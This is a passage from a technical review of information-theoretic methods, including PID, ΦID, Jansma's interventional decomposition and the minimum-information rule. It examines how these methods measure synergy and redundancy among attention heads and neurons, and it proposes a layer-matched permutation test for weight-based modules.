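These measures are hard to use as tests of mechanisms, mainly because components in a trained network rarely vary independently. Suppose two heads detect the same word, which appears in half of the inputs, so the heads are always active or inactive together. A later unit copies only the first head's signal. In the recordings, either head predicts the unit perfectly, so PID gives 1 bit of redundancy. But the second head could not replace the first, because the unit receives no input from it.

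The unit might instead be an AND gate over the two heads. The recordings would be identical, and PID would again give 1 bit of redundancy, but removing either head would silence the unit and the interaction term would be +1. An OR gate would also produce the same recordings. Since all three units have the same joint distribution, no measure that uses only this distribution can distinguish them, however much data we collect.

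Redundant information makes a system robust only if later components can use whichever signal remains. This weakens the common inference from redundancy to robustness. Riedl and Rosas argue that redundant information makes a system robust because several signals carry it. Their argument holds for the OR gate, but not for the AND gate or the unit that reads only one head.

Correlations between inputs can hide synergy. If the two inputs to an XOR unit always match, the unit always outputs 0. Its output then has no entropy, so there is no information to decompose, even though the weights implement XOR, a standard example of synergy.

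Some researchers try to separate the two kinds of redundancy statistically. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) splits redundancy into a source part, which comes from correlations between the inputs, and a non-source part. It varies the correlation between the inputs of an AND gate. All the redundancy is source redundancy when the inputs always match, and none of it is when they are independent. The split helps detect the influence of the data, but it can't show which gate produced the output when the inputs always match.

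One remedy is to choose inputs on which the components vary more independently. In the example, text that activates only one of the two heads would quickly distinguish the three units. But such text may not exist, and a third component could still drive both the heads and the output. Setting the components' values directly avoids both problems.

### Decomposing the effects of interventions

Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, argues that a causal measure must use interventions because recordings alone do not determine what causes what. Jansma replaces the mutual information in PID with a maximal average causal effect, which is the largest change in the average output that setting a given group of variables can produce.

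Let e₁ and e₂ be the effects of setting each variable alone, and e₁₂ the effect of setting both. Then

redundant effect = smaller of e₁ and e₂

unique effect of the first = e₁ − redundant effect

unique effect of the second = e₂ − redundant effect

synergistic effect = e₁₂ − larger of e₁ and e₂

The variables we don't set keep their usual distribution, so the results can depend on the data. Jansma illustrates this with gates whose inputs are each 1 with probability p, independently of one another.

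| Gate | Redundant | Unique to first input | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − p | 0 | p |
| AND | p | 0 | 1 − p |
| XOR | size of 1 − 2p | 0 | 1 − size of 1 − 2p |
| Copy of the first input | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When p is 0.1, the inputs to an OR gate are usually 0, so changing either one usually changes the output, and 0.9 of the effect is redundant. When p is 0.9, the inputs are usually 1, so changing only one usually leaves the output at 1. Setting both inputs to 0 is the only reliable way to turn the gate off, so 0.9 of the effect is synergistic. The gate resembles the earlier unit whose interaction term changed sign with its background input.

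For an AND gate, the redundant share of the information under ordinary PID barely changes with p. The minimum-information rule gives 42% when p is 0.1, 38% when p is 0.5 and 40% when p is 0.9, while Jansma's redundant shares are 10%, 50% and 90%. The results differ because Jansma measures changes in the average output, not bits. Intervening does not explain the difference, because when the inputs are independent, setting an input gives the same averages as observing it.

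Intervening matters when the inputs are correlated. The next table shows both methods applied to two inputs that always match because they have a common cause. Each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Unit | PID from recordings | Jansma's decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first input | 1 bit redundant | 1 unique to the first input |
| AND | 1 bit redundant | 0.5 redundant, 0.5 synergistic |
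| OR | 1 bit redundant | 0.5 redundant, 0.5 synergistic |
| XOR | No information, because the output is constant | 1 synergistic |

Jansma's method identifies the unit that reads only one input and reveals the synergy in the XOR unit. It still doesn't distinguish AND from OR in this example, whereas the interaction term does because it compares specific "present" and "absent" states.

The method also inherits a weakness of the minimum-information rule, as one of Jansma's other examples shows. Two chemicals with concentrations x₁ and x₂ produce a third at the rate

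k₁ × x₁ + k₂ × x₂ + k₃ × x₁ × x₂

This has the same form as the earlier description of two components in series. Jansma sets k₁ to 10, k₂ to 1 and both concentrations to 1, and lets an intervention raise either concentration by 1. If k₃ is zero, the two effects add. Under the decomposition, however, 1/11 of the total effect is redundant, 1/11 is synergistic and 9/11 is unique to the first chemical. Two components can therefore show equal redundancy and synergy without interacting, so the interaction term is worth reporting as well.

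Jansma also tests the method on a language model that rates how positive a sentence is, by appending words to sentences such as "this movie is". The effects can be positive or negative, so the test uses a version of redundancy that keeps the sign. As expected, the words in "horribly bad" have a strong negative redundant effect. The words in "not bad" have a negative redundant effect but a strong positive synergistic one. The experiment intervenes on words rather than components, but the same calculation would work for heads or neurons.

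### How many terms, and how much data?

A full PID becomes impractical as the number of sources grows. It has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four, because information can be redundant between one source and a pair, between two pairs, and so on. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. Researchers can instead calculate only a few of the terms, look only at pairs or triplets (which misses synergy among larger groups), or use a summary such as O-information.

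A second problem is that limited data creates spurious information. Suppose two components have nothing to do with a target that is either 0 or 1. We sort each component's activations into 10 bins and collect 1,000 samples. The simplest estimate of mutual information is then too high by about

(number of source states − 1) × (number of target states − 1) ÷ (2 × number of samples × ln 2)

The error is 0.006 bits for one component, which has 10 states, and 0.071 bits for the pair, which has 100. The difference, about 0.065 bits, appears as synergy under the minimum-information rule. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend correcting for bias and comparing every result with the same calculation on shuffled data.

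The problem gets much worse with many dimensions. The output of a GPT-2 small head has 64 dimensions, so even if we record only the sign of each, there are about 18 billion billion possible states, too many for any dataset to cover.

Binning reduces the number of states, but the result depends on where the boundaries fall. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, and the target is 1 if the activation lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. The activation provides 1 bit about the target when sorted into four equal bins, but none when sorted into two. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) converts the text of each reasoning step into a vector and then sorts the vectors into discrete groups, so its estimates also depend on how the groups are chosen.

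Another shortcut is to assume that all the variables follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which makes mutual information easy to calculate from correlations. Liardi and colleagues note that several definitions of redundancy, including the minimum-information rule, agree for two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target. But real activations need not be Gaussian, and variables can be related nonlinearly without being correlated. If an XOR gate has independent, balanced inputs, its output is uncorrelated with either of them. The Gaussian estimate of the mutual information between the two inputs together and the output is then zero instead of 1 bit, so it misses the synergy that PID is meant to find.

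Neural networks can also estimate the parts. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses this approach for models that answer questions about images, with image and text vectors as the two sources. It uses only multiple-choice questions, because grouping free-form answers would make the results depend on the grouping method. It also averages the model's answer probabilities instead of counting its top choices. Counting would make a model that gives every option the same probability look certain if ties always went to the first option.

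Some studies avoid high-dimensional outputs by reducing each one to a single number. Riedl and Rosas describe research on language models that records the norm (length) of each attention head's output at every token and applies ΦID to these values. The norm measures how strongly a head writes to the residual stream but omits the direction, which determines what the head writes and which later components can read it.

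For example, the outputs (3, 4), (4, −3) and (−3, −4) all have a norm of 5, although the second is perpendicular to the first and the third is its exact opposite. If a name-mover head writes "Mary" and "John" with equal strength, its norm carries no information about which name it wrote. Two heads that both write strongly on the same tokens can also look redundant even if they write unrelated things. Projecting each head's output onto a direction that a later component reads would keep more of the relevant signal, but this requires identifying that direction first.

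### Should claims of emergence rest on PID?

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely, for everything from interacting attention heads to teams of AI agents that outperform their members. They propose a common criterion: a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. Using this criterion would at least require people who disagree about emergence to state which parts and which target they mean.

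One of their tests measures how well two components together predict their own joint future, and treats any synergy as a capacity for emergence. Another starts with a property V of the whole system, such as the total error of a group of agents, and calculates

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − sum over parts of I(part now; V later)

Ψ is the information that V, a feature of the whole system, gives about its own future, minus the sum of what each part gives about that future. A positive Ψ is meant to show that the whole predicts its own future better than its parts can. Suppose V records whether two random bits match, and the bits change but V never does. V then predicts its future perfectly and neither bit alone predicts it at all, so Ψ is +1. But if ten components all hold the same persistent bit, and V is that bit, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9, because the formula subtracts the same information ten times. Redundancy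 could therefore hide some synergy, so Riedl and Rosas treat a negative Ψ as inconclusive.

The test for emergence capacity has a more serious weakness under the minimum-information rule. Suppose two components each keep their own random bit and never affect each other. Their joint future is a copy of two independent bits, for which the rule gives 1 bit of synergy. The test would therefore find a capacity for emergence even though the components don't interact.

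Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule can give nonzero redundancy for uncorrelated sources, and they recommend checking results with a second measure that could give a different answer. But in their main example, a study of AI agents that guess numbers together, they compare the minimum-information rule with Williams and Beer's original definition, which also gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy in this case. They sensibly advise researchers to first test their methods on simple gates with known answers, including one for which the minimum-information rule and BROJA give different results.

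They also say that the theory does not determine the parts, the target, the time interval or the definition of redundancy, so someone who studies heads may reach a different conclusion from someone who studies layers. They do not think synergy in recordings is enough to establish a causal mechanism, because a group of components can look synergistic even if no single mechanism combines them all. They therefore recommend supporting claims about mechanisms with ablations.

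## Testing module boundaries with information measures

Several recent studies apply information measures to the attention heads of language models. They find that synergy is highest in the middle layers and that redundancy forms clearer modules than synergy. But they build their networks of heads from activity, so they do not show whether modules found in the weights predict anything. A direct test would start from the weights and would need to be one that a bad grouping could fail.

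### Synergy by layer

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) gave 60 short prompts to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The prompts ranged from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue between old friends. Each model wrote a 100-token response to each prompt, and the researchers recorded the norm of every head's output at every token. They then used ΦID to measure persistent synergy and persistent redundancy between each pair of heads. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs (experts), they analysed pairs of experts instead.

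They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy values over all its partners, ranked the heads from lowest to highest on each average, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. For example, a head that ranks 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores 70. In every model, the middle layers had the highest scores and the early and late layers the lowest.

These scores are relative and average zero in any model, even one in which redundancy exceeds synergy for every head. The pattern shows where synergy is high compared with the rest of the model, but not whether it exceeds redundancy there.

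The pattern comes from training. At the earliest public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, the scores looked random. The peak in the middle layers appeared gradually during training, while the architecture stayed the same.

Earlier studies had linked synergy to learning. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. Networks trained on this task can show grokking, where they memorise the training examples long before they suddenly generalise. The researchers grouped neurons with similar activity into ten clusters and calculated the O-information of every combination of clusters. An early peak in synergy seemed to predict grokking. The most synergistic clusters could also learn the task on their own, but in some networks the remaining neurons did not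 do much worse. Clauw and colleagues call their causal findings preliminary. For future work, they suggested grouping neurons by spectral clustering. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Proca and colleagues that connects synergy with learning several tasks.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied almost the same method to ten maths word problems, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. In five models, the most synergistic heads were again away from the outermost layers, but their exact position varied. They were in the early-to-middle layers of two Qwen3 models, alternated with redundant heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and were spread more widely in Gemma 3 12B.

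Zhang and colleagues also tested what the middle layers represent. They trained a classifier to recognise patterns such as ABBA from what a single layer adds to the residual stream. They trained it on one set of words ("cat dog dog cat") and tested it on another ("oil pig pig oil"). It did best with the middle layers, where the identity of individual words was harder to recover. This suggests that these layers represent relations between words, but not that pairs of synergistic heads compute those relations.

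### Removing and training the synergistic heads

Both groups found that synergistic heads matter more than others. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads one after another and found that starting with the most synergistic changed the models' output probabilities more than removing heads in random order. They also added noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads. This lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding noise to random heads did, and adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered it least. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on word problems also fell most when synergistic heads were removed first, less when heads were removed at random, and least when redundant heads were removed first.

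Training only the synergistic heads can also improve a model more than training other heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5.0 above the redundant half. Supervised training on worked solutions produced no significant difference. The researchers suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which any head can support, whereas reinforcement learning encourages generalisation.

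These results have two weaknesses as evidence about interactions. The more obvious one is that they don't fully separate synergy from depth. Most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, so removing them first mostly removes middle-layer heads. Neither paper describes random controls with the same number of heads from each layer. Zhang and colleagues left out the first and last layers, which helps, but middle layers could still matter more for reasons unrelated to synergy. One could check this by shuffling the synergy scores within each layer and repeating the experiment. If removing heads by their real scores still did more damage than removing them by the shuffled scores, the real scores would contain information beyond depth.

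The other weakness is that the experiments remove heads cumulatively, which measures only the combined damage. They therefore show that the scores identify important heads, but not that those heads depend on each other.

### Redundancy forms modules, and synergy crosses them

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also built two graphs of each model, one with synergy as the edge strength and one with redundancy. The redundancy graph was consistently more modular, while the synergy graph had higher global efficiency. Global efficiency is the average of 1 ÷ (shortest distance) over all pairs of nodes, where stronger edges count as shorter distances, so it is high when strong paths connect most pairs. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar contrast, though less clearly in Gemma, and warn that the contrast depends on how one constructs the graphs.

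In these graphs, components in the same module mostly repeat each other's information, while synergy connects components throughout the network. This makes it harder to define a module as a group of components that produce something together. If modules in the weights are similar, researchers who study one module at a time will miss much of the synergy. The pair scores from the IOI circuit support this, since average synergy was highest between heads with different roles.

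However, an edge in these graphs measures how the norms of two heads' outputs vary together during a response, not whether the heads are connected through weights. The norms can vary together even if the heads never communicate.

The synergy edges have a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues use the minimum-information rule, which gives positive synergy even for two unrelated heads that each keep their own random bit. For such a pair, persistent redundancy is 0 and persistent synergy is 2 bits. The rule creates false redundancy in some of ΦID's 16 terms and offsets it with negative values in others. Four terms are +1, four are −1, persistent synergy is +2 and the rest are 0, so the total is still the correct 2 bits. If both heads hold the same bit instead, persistent redundancy is 1 bit and persistent synergy is 0.

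Twelve heads in three groups of four are enough to reproduce the contrast between the graphs. The heads in each group all hold the same persistent bit, and the three bits are independent.

| Graph | Edge within a group (18 pairs) | Edge between groups (48 pairs) | Q for the three groups | Global efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1 bit | 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Synergy | 0 | 2 bits | −0.33 | 0.86 |

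The strongest edge in each graph has length 1 when calculating global efficiency. No other division of the synergy graph has a Q above zero. None of these heads affects any other, yet the redundancy graph is modular and the synergy graph is efficient.

Real norms are noisier than this. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also describe a different rule, Williams and Beer's original definition of redundancy, but that rule has the same flaw. The "synergistic" heads may therefore be those whose activity is steady and unlike that of other heads. This could also explain why removing them does so much damage, because heads that duplicate nothing are hard to replace.

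A simple control could show how much of the synergy is real. For each pair of heads, it would compare one head's norms from the response to one prompt with the other head's norms from the response to another. The heads cannot have interacted across separate responses, so any remaining synergy comes from the measure.

### A pair score that cannot show synergy

The choice of measure also decides the result in Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*. Bouchaffra treats heads as players in a game and groups of heads as coalitions. After several simplifications, the value of a coalition is the joint entropy of its heads' outputs. Each output records only which positions the head attends to most. The score for a pair is

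H(first head) + H(second head) − H(both heads)

This is the mutual information between the two heads. It can't be negative, so no pair can appear synergistic. It also doesn't depend on the model's answer. If the answer is the XOR of two independent heads, the heads are perfectly synergistic about the answer, but their pair score is zero.

Scores for three heads can be positive or negative. Bouchaffra calculated them for GPT-2, TinyLlama and BERT using 500 maths problems. Every score was negative, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy among the three heads.

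The published scores may have a simpler explanation. The entropy estimated from 500 examples can't exceed ln 500 = 6.215 nats, and almost all of BERT's pair scores in the first layer are 6.215. This would happen if every head produced a different output on every example. All the entropies would then be 6.215, so each pair would score 6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215, and each group of three would score −6.215 under the sign convention in the paper's appendix. Unrelated heads would get the same scores if their outputs were varied enough.

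GPT-2's first layer fits this explanation too. Its pair scores range from about 5.4 to 6.2, and head 1 has a lower entropy than the others. If head 1's entropy is about 5.4 and all the other entropies are at the maximum, the score for heads 0, 1 and 2 should be about −5.4, which matches the reported score of −5.403.

Bouchaffra also used the scores to choose which heads to remove. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38.0. The scores therefore help to find heads whose removal harms prediction less. But a head's score is its own entropy plus half the sum of its pair scores, so this result is not evidence of either synergy or redundancy.

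### Weight modules and activity modules in the same network

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, compared modularity in weights with modularity in activity. They trained small recurrent networks either to remember two separate bits or to separate a sum of two chaotic signals. They divided the neurons into two equal groups before training, which penalised mutual information between the groups. They did 20 runs of each task and calculated Q for the two groups, once with the absolute weights as edges and once with the correlations between neurons' activities.

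| Task | Q from weights | Q from activity |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering two bits | 0.114 | 0.299 |
| Separating two signals | 0.088 | 0.375 |

For two groups of equal volume, Q is at most 0.5. A Q of 0.114 then means that about 61% of the weight is inside the groups, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A Q of 0.375 means that about 88% of the correlation is inside them.

Activity modules also appeared earlier in training. Tomoda and colleagues suggest that specialised activity comes first and probably drives the changes in the weights. But their penalty acted directly on activity, so we would expect activity to change first. Training without this penalty might produce a different order.

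The networks were also trained with a penalty on large weights. Without it, the weights of the networks that separated signals were barely modular (Q = 0.013), but their activity was as modular as before (0.380). So if a weight-based grouping fails a test, the network may still have functional modules that don't show up in its weights.

Low mutual information between groups can also be misleading, because it doesn't show that the groups divide the task between them. In half of the memory runs, the weights did not form clear modules. In the example that Tomoda and colleagues show, one group performed nearly all of the task, while the other was almost disconnected and mostly produced noise, so the two shared little information.

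Because the groups were set in advance, the study does not show whether clustering the weights would have found them. Tomoda and colleagues did recover the groups almost perfectly by clustering the activity of the signal-separation networks. They also cite a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues, in which a recurrent network trained on many tasks developed specialised clusters without preset groups. Clustering the weights of such a network, and then measuring interactions within and between the clusters, would be closer to a proper test of weight-based modules.

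### A test that weight-based modules could fail

None of these studies tests the prediction that interactions are stronger within weight-based modules than between them. A fair test has four steps:

1. Fix the groups using the weights alone, including how many groups there are and how to calculate the strength of an edge.
2. Choose the measure, the target and the smallest difference that would matter before measuring any interactions.
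3. Change the inputs deliberately, and switch components on and off independently of each other.
4. Compare the groups with random groups of the same sizes that have the same number of components from each layer.

Choosing the measure in advance prevents researchers from trying different measures until one matches their modules. Redundancy has many definitions, and researchers can combine each with different targets. If a researcher tries 20 independent combinations and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

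A researcher can test a pair of components by switching each one independently, so that it keeps its normal value half the time and takes its value from a corrupted input the other half. The researcher then measures how much information the two switch settings give about the model's answer. Because the settings are independent, any redundancy must come from how the model uses the two components, not from correlations in the data, such as text that activates both. The same runs also provide the interaction term, which is needed to distinguish AND gates from OR gates because PID gives both the same values.

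Redundancy and synergy should have separate scores. If redundancy is stronger within modules but synergy is stronger between them, as in the activity graphs, the boundaries are real, but researchers cannot study each module in isolation.

Hod and colleagues compared weight clusters with random groups from the same layer, which is the same kind of control as in the fourth step. Matching by layer matters because depth alone can make a grouping look successful, as a small example shows.

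### Twelve components in three modules

In a hypothetical network with four layers of three components each, clustering the weights gives three modules, each with one component from every layer. Of the 66 pairs of components, 18 are within modules and 48 are between them. In 12 of those 48 pairs, both components are in the same layer.

For each prompt, the experiment needs 79 runs: one with all the components on, 12 with one off and 66 with two off. Each pair then gets a score for how strongly its two components interact. The same experiment on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would need 10,441 runs per prompt.

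The 66 scores aren't independent, as an ordinary significance test would assume, because each component appears in 11 pairs and one unusual component can affect all 11. A permutation test avoids this assumption by keeping the scores fixed and regrouping the components at random. If the average within-group score is higher for the real modules than for almost all random groupings, chance is an unlikely explanation.

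There are 5,775 ways to divide 12 components into three groups of four. Only 216 of them put one component from each layer in every group. Shuffling the module labels within each layer generates these 216.

Now suppose that the modules have no effect on the scores, which depend only on layers. Pairs in different layers score 0.2 and pairs in the same layer score 0, perhaps because components in the same layer can't send input to each other. The real modules contain no pairs from the same layer, so the average score is 0.20 within modules and 0.15 between them. Only 216 of the 5,775 possible groupings, including the real one, have a within-module average this high. A test that matches only the sizes of the groups would give a p-value of 216/5,775, or 0.037, and most researchers would call the result significant. A test that also matches layers compares only those 216 groupings, which all have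 the same average, so it gives a p-value of 1.

Matching also prevents a single strong interaction from deciding the result. Two components in different layers share a group in a third of the matched groupings, so if theirs were the only interaction in the network, the p-value could not be below 0.33.

### Confirmation, refutation and an uninformative result

The table shows three possible outcomes for this network. It omits the 12 pairs in the same layer because no matched grouping can put them in the same group. The last two columns count the matched groupings, including the real one, whose average within-group score is at least as high as the real grouping's.

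| Outcome | Average within modules (18 pairs) | Average between modules (36 pairs) | Groupings at least as good, out of 216 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Refutation | 0.16 | 0.17 | 118 | 0.55 |
| Uninformative | 0.22 | 0.14 | 30 | 0.14 |

In the first case, the real modules beat every alternative, giving a p-value of 0.005, the lowest that 216 groupings allow. The modules would then have to pass again on new prompts. Pairs within modules contribute 18 × 0.30 = 5.4 to the total score, and pairs between modules contribute 36 × 0.10 = 3.6. Even when the modules pass the test this clearly, studying them separately would miss the 40% of the interaction that crosses a boundary.

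A high p-value refutes a grouping only if the interaction scores are reliable, because noisy scores also produce high p-values. Researchers can check reliability by calculating the scores separately on two halves of the prompts. If the same pairs score high in both halves but are no more common within modules than between them, the grouping has failed. If the high-scoring pairs differ between halves, the scores are too noisy for any grouping to have passed.

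The third case is inconclusive. The difference is in the right direction, but 30 of the 216 groupings do at least as well. If the scores are noisy, more prompts would help. If they are already reliable, the network may have too few components for a clear answer, and the researcher needs a larger network.

The test can't work if each module consists of entire layers, because shuffling labels within layers then changes nothing. The real grouping is the only matched one, so the p-value is always 1. The test therefore can't support a claim that the middle layers as a whole form a synergistic module, since the effect of the module can't be separated from the effect of depth. Testing such a claim requires comparing different groups of heads within the middle layers.

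### Calibrating the test on known circuits

A failed test could mean that the proposed modules are wrong or that the test is too weak to detect real ones. Researchers can check whether the test is too weak by running it on models whose circuits they already know.

Tests of an information measure could begin with components that cannot interact, such as the two heads in Adhikari's single-layer model. If the measure finds strong synergy between their contributions to the logit difference, it is not measuring interaction. Most of the Tracr programs in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* would serve the same purpose. Models with built-in AND and OR gates would then show whether the measure detects real interactions and gives them the correct sign.

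One could calibrate the whole test by building several separate programs into the same model. The components of each program would form a true module, and a researcher who did not know the programs would have to find the modules from the weights. Adding a few connections between the programs would show how the test performs when the boundaries are less clear.

Compiled models, however, have none of the interference that makes virtual weights unreliable in trained models. Models trained to reproduce compiled programs, like those Tan and colleagues used to test their method, are more realistic, but they may learn a different way to do the same task. Researchers would need to confirm the circuit with ablations before treating it as the right answer. The networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to add two pairs of numbers are another option, because the two sums use almost separate weights.

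Suppose researchers run the test on 40 models with built-in modules and 40 without. It finds modules in 34 of the first 40 and wrongly finds them in two of the others. The researchers then test a new network that they think has a 50% chance of having modules, and the test finds none. The probability that the network has modules falls from 50% to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.95), or about 14%. If the test had found modules in only ten of the 40 models that had them, a negative result would lower the probability only to 44%.
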